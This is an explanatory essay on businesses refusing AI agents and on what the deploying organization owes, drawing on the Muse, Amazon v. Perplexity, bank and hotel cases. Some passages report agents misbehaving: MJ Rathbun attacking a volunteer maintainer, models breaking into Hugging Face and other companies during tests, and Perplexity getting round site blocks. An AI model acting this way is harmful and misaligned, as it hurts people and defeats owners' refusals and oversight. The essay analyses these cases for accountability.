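# Should the deploying organization answer for an AI agent that others refuse to deal with?

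## What it means for an AI agent to be cut off

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems. It might book a table, buy shoes, send an invoice or move money, and each of these acts needs another party willing to deal with it. In 2026 many parties began refusing. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, 2026) lists banks, an airline and a reviews site among those now turning agents away. Exclusion means another party's refusal to deal any further with an agent, with the organization that runs it, or with a whole class of agents. The refusal doesn't settle what the organization behind the agent then owes, or to whom.

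### The parties

The operator of an agent is the organization or person that puts it to work and sets its task and permissions. The developer builds the agent or the model inside it. The user is the person the agent acts for. A counterparty is anyone or anything the agent deals with, such as a shop, a bank, a website or another agent.

Agency is more complicated when the agent is an AI, because the agent has a developer, who defines what it can do at all. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls the developer "a third person in the room". An estate agent who deals with a tenant on a landlord's behalf has no equivalent. The developer may also stay involved after the sale. According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), a developer that hosts the system chose every feature the user meets, maintains it and may revise it. The same paper leaves open whether, when somebody else hosts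 the system, the duties fall on the original developer, the local operator or neither.

One company can fill several of these roles. A firm that writes its own agent to order its own office supplies is developer, operator and user together. Amazon is a counterparty when it blocks other companies' shopping agents, but it also runs Buy for Me, a feature that buys other brands' goods on those brands' own sites, as InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported in *Обмеження та заборони* (2026). Some suppliers rent out ready-made agents and sometimes send engineers to adapt the software in the client's offices, so it may take a close reading of the contract to tell which firm sets the permissions. Shapira and colleagues faced this difficulty in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), their case studies of misbehaving agents. They concluded that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under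 current designs", and left open whether it lies with the agent's owner, the user who triggered the act or the deploying organization.

### A booking agent and three hotel groups

In a hypothetical case, a mid-sized online travel company licenses agent software from a supplier and uses it to find each customer the cheapest suitable room. Many hotels let guests cancel for free until shortly before arrival, so for each trip the agent reserves rooms at six hotels, keeps checking prices, and cancels five of the bookings just before the deadline.

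One traveler doing this by hand would hardly bother anyone. But the company arranges 10,000 trips a month, so its agent makes 60,000 reservations and cancels 50,000 of them. Hotels that looked full turn guests away and then have empty rooms on the night. Nobody at the company told the agent to hoard rooms, but its instructions set no limit on how many it could hold at once.

Three hotel groups, here called Alder, Birch and Cedar, respond differently. Alder finds the pattern in its booking records and disables the agent's account, but the travel company's human staff can still book by phone. Birch stops dealing with the travel company altogether, including by phone. Cedar refuses every agent that runs on the same supplier's software, which shuts out the agents of a dozen other companies that had limited them to one reservation per trip.

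### Targets and grounds

Alder cuts off one agent, Birch cuts off everything run by one operator, and Cedar cuts off a whole class. Class exclusion means refusing every member of a category because of the category's risk, without judging each member. It may have exceptions. Southern (2026) reported in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that Reuters and Time block AI bots by default and let in only those on an approved list.

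Blocking only one agent seems fairer, but the counterparty must be able to tell that agent from the rest. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to list, by name, which automated visitors they will accept. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Amazon could not use this file to keep out Muse, an agent made by Meta, because Muse had no name of its own to list. Amazon relied on its conditions of use instead. A hotel that has no way to single out one agent must either admit them all or refuse them all.

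There is also a respectable argument for excluding more than one agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that operators start many copies from a single specification, so one flaw recurs in all of them. Blocking one copy then achieves very little. How many agents to exclude should depend on the source of the fault. If the missing limit on held rooms is a gap in the travel company's instructions, Cedar has gone too far. If the supplier's software holds spare rooms by default, and other clients avoided trouble only by switching that off, Cedar's caution is easier to understand, though it still affects the clients who switched it off. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) offers a way to base exclusion on conduct, in which websites publish their rules in a form agents can read, welcome the agents that comply, and focus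 on blocking those that don't.

The reasons for an exclusion vary independently of its target. Alder has proof of misconduct in its own records. Birch has lost very few rooms and is acting on suspected risk after hearing about Alder's trouble. Cedar mentions the dropped rooms in its announcement, but it is also about to launch its own booking agent and would like travelers to use that instead. A company acting on this kind of commercial interest has good reason to describe it as something else. The reasons for real refusals vary too. Yelp admits agents whose makers pay for its data, a policy that Neely calls "a price list, not a principle", while JPMorgan Chase cites security when it keeps agents out of customer accounts.

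Some agents are blocked even though no one decided to exclude them. Walmart is one of Meta's partners, but InternetUA reports that Muse ran into checks on Walmart's site that the company had not designed to block it. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) reports that sites' defenses sometimes block agents after mistaking them for scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk.

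### Why a refusal does not prove fault

A refusal is evidence of fault only to the extent that counterparties refuse faulty agents more often than sound ones. In an invented example, 10 of 100 agents are faulty, and a shop refuses 9 of the faulty agents and 54 of the 90 sound ones. A refused agent then has a one in seven chance of being faulty (9 of 63), up from one in ten before the refusal, so an observer learns only a little. If a site refuses every agent, as a publisher does when it bars all bots by default, the chance stays at one in ten and an observer learns nothing about the agent from the refusal. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that *The Wall Street Journal* has now adopted this policy too.

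Counterparties can also disagree about the same agent. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, observed that Amazon banned Muse while Shopify, which provides the software behind many online shops, welcomed it. Either at least one of those decisions rests on something other than the agent's conduct, or the two companies must differ on how much risk is tolerable.

Several refusals together may be evidence against an agent if the parties reached them separately. Of the three parties that refused the travel company's agent, only Alder examined anything. Birch relied on Alder's experience, and Cedar had its own product to sell, so the three refusals amount to one finding. Alder's booking records are damning evidence against the agent, and they would be just as damning if Birch and Cedar had never acted.

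### Four duties

"Answering for" an agent covers at least four duties, so two people can agree that the travel company should do it while meaning quite different things.

The lightest requirement is that the organization be identifiable, so that anyone the agent affects can find out who stands behind it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls tying each action to a human principal "thin" identification, and compares it to the know-your-customer rules that require banks to establish who their clients are. A travel company with an office and a website can do this without much trouble. But identification can fail completely in other cases. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibilities that an owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. Part of the remedy is technical. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare's *Building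 an open Agentic Internet* describes, lets a bot identify itself cryptographically to each site it visits, so that an impostor can't just use its name. The name must still lead to a company that Alder can write to or sue.

A second duty is to stop the agent and repair the fault. For the travel company, that means switching the agent off and then capping the number of rooms it may hold. The order to stop has to reach every running copy of the agent. A new limit can also fail to take effect. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent whose company cuts its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent read its limit only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above $10,000.

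Someone else may also be the one able to fix the fault. If it is in the supplier's software, the travel company can work around it for its own customers but cannot fix it for the supplier's other clients. With open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, however, the operator may be the only party able to act, because people can use and modify these models outside the original developer's control, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*.

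Alder also wants compensation for its empty rooms, and the guests it turned away might want some as well. Compensation matters because the act often cannot be undone. Once an agent has made a commitment to another organization, its operator cannot reverse it alone. People outside the transaction are in a worse position than Alder. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reports that effects on third parties were clear in 30 of the artifacts studied, and that those parties rarely got notice of the act or any way to challenge it. A family that found Alder's hotel full, for example, does not know that an agent was involved.

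The remaining duty is for the operator to bear exclusion itself, as the travel company does at Birch. Exclusion doesn't compensate anyone or repair any harm, so its defenders have to justify it by the protection it gives the counterparty and the incentive it gives operators to take care. That incentive weakens if the operator can come back under a new name.

Each of these duties can apply without the others. A public register could require the travel company only to give its name. An insurer could pay Alder in full without revealing which client ran the agent, and a booking platform could insist on the cap on held rooms without awarding any money. Birch can keep refusing the company even after the company has named itself, fixed the agent and paid everyone. Whether Birch should then let the company back in is a question of reinstatement, which means restoring access after a repair or a mistaken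 exclusion.

### Who loses

Dropped reservations and the blocks that follow hurt slightly different groups of people. Dropped reservations hurt hotels by leaving rooms empty. Blocking the agent also hurts hotels, because they lose the 10,000 real stays it brought each month alongside the 50,000 dropped reservations. According to Neely's summary, Meta made this point about its own agent, saying that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it.

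The block also helps travelers who could not find a room while the agent was hoarding reservations. But it hurts the company's own customers, who never asked for six reservations and can no longer have the agent move their booking when a flight changes. The travel company loses commission at all three hotel groups, and at Birch it also loses the work of its phone desk, which did nothing wrong.

The companies that Cedar shut out have the strongest complaint. They used the same software, set the limit that the travel company forgot, and lost access anyway. This is collateral harm, meaning loss that exclusion causes to people who took no part in the misconduct. They were already behaving well, so they cannot regain access by behaving better.

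### Why banks, sanctions and domain names

The exclusion of AI agents is too recent to have left much of a record, so the evidence on whether it makes operators careful has to come partly from older fields. Banking, sanctions and internet domain names are useful comparisons because in each, an intermediary is pressed to answer for parties it does not fully control. A correspondent bank holds an account and makes payments for another bank, the respondent, whose customers it does not know directly. A company under sanctions law must keep its goods and money from people on a government's list, who may be several transactions away. A registrar sells domain names and receives complaints when a buyer uses one for fraud. The travel company is in much the same position, because another firm trained its agent's model and no employee checks the agent's individual bookings.

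The comparison with banks is limited because an operator can copy or rename an agent far more easily than anyone can set up a bank. A bank that loses its correspondents cannot quickly reopen as a different bank, because it would need a new license, capital and staff. AI agents can "copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will", as Arbel and colleagues write. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or close to ninety agents for each person found.

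## Cases of AI agents being refused or blocked

Meta released Muse in September 2026 as a personal agent that could send email, book travel and shop. Within weeks, several large companies had refused to deal with it. People using xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an agent called Instinct also complained of blocks, but Muse appears in more of that autumn's disputes than any other agent.

### Amazon

Amazon first asked Meta to remove its AI agent, Muse, from Amazon's store. Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026), and Amazon then blocked Muse. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports the most specific accusation, that Muse seemed to capture and store customers'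 login details.

If that is true, the fault lies in how Meta built the agent, and Amazon had good reason to refuse every copy of it. But the accusation concerns only Muse, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Those agents may handle passwords just as badly, but Amazon may also want the business for itself. Digiday, a trade publication, described Amazon keeping its distance from outside AI firms while it built up Rufus, its own shopping chatbot. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, adds that Amazon designs its store to make people buy more than they came for, which doesn't work on an agent that buys only what it was told to buy. The security complaint is a plausible ground for blocking Muse, but the commercial interest better explains the wider plan.

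Meta replied that blocking an agent blocks the customer behind it. That argument is stronger against a small shop than against Amazon, whose customers can easily buy the item on the site themselves. Meta soon stopped pressing the point and made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and other retailers, according to a Verge report excerpted on Slashdot, a technology news site. When users said that Grok couldn't shop on Amazon either, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, responded that maybe he should start a competitor.

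Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that Meta is also developing a standard called Poppy with Sierra, an AI customer service company. Poppy would let a business know that a personal agent is acting for a customer. This would help with Amazon's complaint about transparency, but if Muse does store passwords, Meta would have to change Muse as well. Meanwhile, people who shopped through the agent have lost the service, whether or not their own passwords were ever at risk.

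### The banks

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, explained the bank's block during a quarterly earnings call on October 13, saying it would not let in "just any outside agent" because the risk to clients and the bank was too great. A spokesperson told Hong that JPMorgan stops agents that try to access accounts by obtaining customers' banking credentials, but supports data sharing through open banking providers, which pass on account data with the customer's permission. Muse already collects balances and transactions through one of these providers, Plaid, so a JPMorgan customer may still be able to ask Muse about last month's spending, but can't have it log in and pay the electricity bill.

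Security is a more convincing reason for a bank to block agents than for Amazon, because a shopper can usually return the wrong stroller, but a bank may not be able to recover money sent to the wrong account. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report that some tools had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify it. Charles Schwab also gave security as its reason. Abdullahi's *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (2026) describes the same worry among major US banks generally.

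A bank can reduce this risk without refusing every agent. In August the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Customers could have the assistants analyze a portfolio or prepare a trade, but had to approve each trade themselves. The assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. These limits made the agent's trustworthiness matter much less. They wouldn't satisfy a JPMorgan customer who wants an agent to pay bills, since the payment is the risky part.

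Banks also have commercial reasons to refuse agents. An agent that can move money could shift a customer's savings each week to whichever bank paid the most interest, which many depositors currently don't bother to do. JPMorgan says it can withstand AI "grabbing deposits", according to the headline of 金融界's *摩根大通(JPM.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the same earnings call, but a bank has every reason to tell its investors so. The route that JPMorgan recommends to agents also isn't free. PYMNTS reports that the bank's 2025 dispute with Plaid over the volume of data requests, only 13% of which came from customers making transactions, ended with an agreement for paid access.

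The bank's warning about losses matters more for the question of who answers for an agent. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) reports, based on a post on X, that Dimon warned that responsibility for misuse could shift when customers give agents access to their accounts. The customer would then pay for a fault in software that somebody else wrote and that the customer cannot inspect. The company that built the agent would lose, at most, some users, and would have a reason to fix the fault only if customers could tell a careful agent from a careless one before losing money. Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still help with finances if more banks blocked it.

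### Yelp, Delta and eBay

Yelp's policy of charging for AI agents' access, which it described to TechCrunch for an October 6 article, is openly commercial. A developer whose agent is refused doesn't need to fix the agent and can gain access by paying.

Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets, and Neely lists this refusal without giving a reason. His general explanation is that a company that has spent twenty years building a direct relationship with its customers doesn't want an intermediary taking customer data and a cut of the margin. That would fit an airline well, but it is a guess about motive, so Delta's refusal can't be confidently classified by reason.

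eBay is harder to understand because its block doesn't match its stated policy. Its user agreement already prohibited "buy-for-me agents" and bots that place orders without human review. One Muse user was doing something much milder. For several weeks the agent had compiled a daily digest of watches for sale, with prices, shipping details and notes on their condition. Then it stopped finding any listings and reported that eBay had blocked it, as Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, recounts. An eBay spokesperson, Sybille St. Arromand, later said that the company permits AI search and discovery and blocks unauthorized scraping, such as collecting data to train models. By that description the watch digest should have been fine.

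eBay did not explain why Muse lost access, and Meta declined to comment. So nobody answered for anything, and the watch collector couldn't know whether Muse had broken a rule or eBay's defenses had made a mistake. In some cases Muse began sending people to outside sites that copied eBay's listings. That outcome is bad for both sides, because eBay loses the visit and the buyer relies on a copy that may be out of date.

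Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst, gave the trade publication Modern Retail a simpler explanation of eBay's policy. He expects every retailer to work with the AI companies that have agreed to a partnership and refuse all the others. St. Arromand did say that eBay was in discussions with potential partners. If Kaziukėnas is right, retailers will refuse even well-behaved agents from companies without a partnership.

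### Held carts and accidental blocks

The RealReal, which sells secondhand designer goods, had a problem much like the travel company's hoarded hotel rooms. The Verge found in October that a shopper could use Meta's agent, Muse, to hold a listing by repeatedly adding it to the cart. Secondhand items are often one of a kind, so another buyer might have had no other chance at the item. It was The RealReal that made the repair, updating its system for handling bots after the report, although the shopper had given the instruction and Meta had built an agent that would carry it out.

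Cloudflare, which provides security and traffic services to websites, argues that sites bear most of the burden of AI agent problems because they see the agent but never the person using it (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Unless the agent carries a credential that separates one user's account from another's, a shop can't ban only the customer who is abusing the cart. It has to put up with the abuse or exclude everyone who uses the same agent.

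Modern Retail reported that Walmart's automated checks accidentally blocked Meta's Muse, even though Walmart had published guidance for AI assistants on its site. The blocks were unjustified, and Meta could not have prevented them by making Muse behave better. Walmart had to adjust its checks, and its own customers lost out until it did.

### Perplexity and the disguised crawler

An earlier case was about whether a company had hidden its traffic, whereas in the autumn disputes everyone knew which company had built the agent. In August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity, an AI search company, from its list of verified bots, which identify themselves honestly and follow Cloudflare's rules. Website owners had complained that Perplexity was reading pages they had closed to it. Cloudflare's engineers set up new sites that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots from them, and asked Perplexity's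 service about their contents. The service gave detailed answers. The engineers also reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests arrived from a program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. Cloudflare added rules to block that program too.

A Perplexity spokesperson dismissed the findings as a sales pitch, and Cloudflare does sell tools for blocking bots. Perplexity then argued that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it is different from crawling the web in bulk. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a firm that rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's. Cloudflare had counted 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day, whereas Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 a day through BrowserBase.

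Perplexity may well have been right about the traffic count. If so, Cloudflare's new rules probably also blocked other BrowserBase clients uninvolved in the dispute. But the test on the unindexed sites doesn't depend on counting traffic. The owner had barred all bots, and the contents reached Perplexity anyway. Perplexity's best defense is that a user's request justifies the visit, but a website owner can reasonably reject that.

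Perplexity admitted no fault, so it offered no remedy. Its users could expect poorer answers about sites that enforced the block. Being refused didn't make Perplexity more open in its separate dispute with Amazon either, which is now in court. According to Masnick, when Amazon tried to block Perplexity's shopping agent, Perplexity got around the block by leaving out the text that normally identifies a program to a website. He points out that browsers and privacy tools do this every day. The omission may not prove bad faith, but it defeats any block that relies on a program identifying itself.

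### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free and widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it because the project wanted a human behind each contribution. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice against AI. Shambaugh described the incident on his own blog.

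In this case, the agent's serious misconduct came after it was refused, and the refusal seems to have triggered it. The refusal was mild, since it concerned one code change and followed a rule that applied to everyone, but the agent still targeted the person who enforced the rule.

At first only the agent responded, by publishing an apology. An agent's apology means very little, because only the operator can switch the agent off or change its instructions, and nobody knew who the operator was. Someone later came forward as the operator but did not give a name, so Shambaugh still had nobody he could sue or hold to a promise. Banning the agent's account would not have helped much either, because the operator could have abandoned the banned identity and returned under a new one (an identity reset) with little more than a new email address. The operator had lost only a rejected code change, whereas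 the attack named Shambaugh, who was an unpaid volunteer.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the model and was running the test, so Hugging Face did not have to search for an operator, and responsibility for both developing and operating the model lay with one company.

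It is less clear what OpenAI owes. Masnick reports a general consensus that prosecutors are unlikely to bring hacking charges, in part because the American statute requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. He argues that the lack of real damage also helps OpenAI. So even a known operator can face little risk of prosecution, and the victim must then rely on a civil claim or the operator's goodwill.

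The news also led Anthropic, a rival developer, to review its own security tests. It found, and publicly reported, that its models had breached three companies. In some of those tests, staff had told the models that their environment was simulated when, because of a configuration error, it was not. The review is good evidence of an operator becoming more careful, but exclusion did not prompt it. The three companies could hardly have refused to deal with Anthropic's models over breaches that had not yet come to light. Anthropic acted because another company's failure had become public and because it had records it could search.

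### What case reports leave out

Journalists are much less likely to hear about a small firm whose agent stops working on a supplier's website than about a dispute between famous companies. Even cases involving large sites can go unnoticed. Those at Cars.com and Amtrak became public only because some users said their agents could no longer get in.

Most blocking may be unannounced. *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, a study of how websites resist AI crawlers, found that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites actively blocked AI-related bots. Only 2% of those sites had a matching restriction in robots.txt. The figures predate the autumn disputes and mainly concern crawlers, but they suggest that published statements don't reliably show how many sites refuse agents.

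Case reports also can't show how often exclusion works. Suppose 40 operators fix a fault after a block and three disguise their agents instead. The three will probably make the news, because a successful repair gives a reporter little to write about. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026) reports that some users are still finding ways around the new blocks, which shows that evasion happens but not how common it is.

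When an operator improves after a refusal, the refusal may not be the cause. Meta is developing the Poppy standard while Amazon blocks Meta's agent, Muse, but a company that wants its agent to deal with thousands of businesses would need a standard like Poppy even if Amazon had let Muse in.

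## Who the law holds responsible for an agent

Amazon was refusing Perplexity's AI agent a year before Meta released Muse. Their dispute led to the first federal appeals court ruling on whether American anti-hacking law applies to agents that shop for people. The ruling is narrow, and most claims against an operator would rest on older law about contracts, negligence and acting on another's behalf.

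### Amazon's warnings to Perplexity

According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon discovered in November 2024 that Perplexity was buying goods for subscribers through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, and Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms. No trial has tested Amazon's account.

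In July 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, the Assistant, which can shop through the customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained in early August. According to Amazon, Perplexity's chief business officer replied that Comet wasn't "agentic", although Perplexity advertised it that way. On August 19 Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past it.

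Amazon raised the matter twice with Perplexity's chief executive in September, without result. Amazon's lawyer then gave Perplexity until November 3 to make the agent identify itself and to stop evading Amazon's blocks (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued on November 4. Perplexity called the legal threat "bullying" (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*).

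Comet sent Amazon the same identifying text as Google Chrome. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that browsers commonly imitate one another because many sites switch off features for a browser they don't recognize. But compatibility doesn't explain the August update. If Amazon's dates are right, Perplexity knew that Amazon had refused its agent and spent the next day getting around the refusal.

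### The March injunction

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). The hours Amazon's staff spent detecting and blocking Comet brought its loss to well over $5,000. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of the password-protected parts of the store and to destroy the customer data they had obtained there. She refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion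 bond in case the order proved wrong.

Her main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2016. Power ran a rival social network, and Facebook users had given it their passwords. Facebook told Power to stop, but Power carried on. The court held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook. It compared Power to somebody who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can throw that person out even though the friend gave permission.

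The Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order on March 16, a day before it would have taken effect, as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported.

### Why the appeals court reversed it

On August 4 three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, so the judges had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers.

The judges traced the network traffic between the customer, Perplexity and Amazon. A customer tells the Assistant what to buy, and the browser on the customer's machine fetches a page from Amazon. The Assistant sends a screenshot of that page to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for navigating the site. The customer's browser then makes the next request, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The clearest description of this process came from a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026),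 a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the judges found it consistent with how both companies described their systems.

The judges also rejected the argument that Perplexity had used the Assistant to gain access. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the customer was the person using it. Amazon's claim under California's anti-hacking statute failed for the same reason, even though that statute defines access more broadly.

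The judges were also cautious because the same words define a crime, and courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity was committing that crime, a customer who sent the Assistant to shop might be its accomplice. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026) reports that the judges thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose individual users to criminal liability. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, because customers who chose the Assistant would blame the Assistant for a bad purchase.

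*Power Ventures* is still good law. The judges observed that the 2016 court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had mostly analyzed whether it had permission. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine, a difference that Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* emphasizes. A developer whose servers contact a website directly may therefore still break the law if it continues after the website tells it to stop.

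Where the software runs therefore matters a great deal. Two agents could buy the same toaster on the same instructions, one through the customer's laptop and the other through a computer in the developer's data center, and only the first would clearly benefit from the ruling. The judges also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent, or an agent with more autonomy, would count as having accessed the site.

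Amazon asked a larger panel of the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). On September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues, and *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's new allegation that Perplexity made a statement to the Ninth Circuit that its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns the path of the traffic, the fact the ruling rests on could turn out to be false.

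### Is the user's permission enough?

Amazon's best argument is that Perplexity's servers control the Assistant. A customer may type a single sentence, and the servers then direct the Assistant around a password-protected account. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports Amazon's point that these servers are not passive. Security strengthens the argument because agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A shop cannot give an agent's orders an extra check if it is unable to tell the agent from a customer.

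Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks why the law shouldn't back up a refusal as clear as Amazon's. He also expects website owners to claim more than they need whenever the law gives them a veto. Amazon's complaint about a worse "shopping experience" looks like an example, since a customer who installs Comet has chosen to skip Amazon's recommendations.

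Wu (2026) argues the opposite in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, that a user's permission should normally be enough. He would have courts presume that an agent carrying out its user's task shares the user's right of access, wherever the agent runs. He draws on the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, in which a police sergeant had searched a license plate database for money, against department policy. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy limited only his purpose. Wu reasons that a customer with a valid password likewise doesn't become an intruder by using software that an online shop dislikes.

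Wu would drop the presumption when the developer uses the visit for its own ends. An agent that buys the toaster and also copies Amazon's prices for its developer's own business would lose it. This is a better test than the location of a server, because it depends on what the agent did. But it is hard for the shop to apply, because the shop never sees the user's instruction. Wu accepts that the shop would have to rely on its own server records and on evidence obtained in a lawsuit. Amazon says its engineers needed a forensic analysis just to separate Comet's traffic from that of human customers.

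The presumption therefore works best for agents that identify themselves. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service*, McCarthy harshly criticizes the March injunction, but he wants courts to protect software that is both "disclosed" and directed by the user. Comet was directed by the user but not disclosed.

The reversal could also leave customers answering for an agent's conduct. The judges noted that Amazon may still regulate its own users through its terms of service, so it could close the accounts of customers who send the Assistant, even though they cannot inspect or repair Comet. Wu finds nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon has done so.

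### Contracts made by software

A website's owner who loses a claim under anti-hacking law may still win a claim for breach of contract. LinkedIn failed to use anti-hacking law to stop hiQ, a data company, from copying public profiles. A court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

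Contract law also gives Alder its most direct claim against the online travel company whose agent reserved six hotel rooms for each trip and cancelled five. If Alder's booking terms forbid speculative reservations, the company has broken them, and Alder doesn't need to prove that anybody was careless. If the terms allow free cancellation, Alder has a harder case, because each of the 50,000 cancellations was permitted and it would have to argue that making them in bulk was bad faith.

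The travel company can't avoid responsibility by saying that no employee saw the bookings. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, provides that software can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what it did. American agency law, in a passage Wu quotes, treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so the bookings are the travel company's own acts.

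A principal, the person or company that a human agent acts for, is bound by what it authorized the agent to do. Under the rule of apparent authority, it must also honor an unauthorized deal if something it said or did led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent had permission.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the other party can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. Suppose the travel company writes to Birch that its agent may reserve up to 50 rooms for tour groups. A month later, the company withdraws that permission internally but tells nobody outside. One running copy of the agent misses the change and reserves 40 rooms. The travel company probably has to pay for them, because Birch had the letter and no reason to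 doubt it.

Courts may not apply the rule to software in exactly this form, because a program is not legally an agent. But if they treat the program as the company's instrument instead, Birch's claim is at least as strong. The same reasoning covers the hypothetical purchasing agent that missed a cut in its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000, so a seller who knew only the old limit could probably enforce a $15,000 deal.

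An operator that switches off a faulty agent must therefore also tell the businesses that have been relying on it. A business that has itself refused the agent has a weaker claim against the operator. Once Alder has disabled the agent's account and the travel company has confirmed that the agent has no further authority, Alder can hardly accept another booking from it and then insist on payment.

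### Negligence and defective products

People who have no contract with the operator usually have to show negligence, meaning that the operator failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. A Canadian tribunal applied this test to a chatbot in 2024. Air Canada's bot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after traveling. The airline argued in effect that the bot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument, held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

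The hotels would have more trouble recovering their losses, because American courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence when the only loss is financial. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover the income they lost when residents moved away, since the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. Alder's lost income from empty rooms is the same kind of loss. Alder can at least rely on its contract, but the family it turned away has no contract and would probably recover nothing for the cost of a more expensive hotel.

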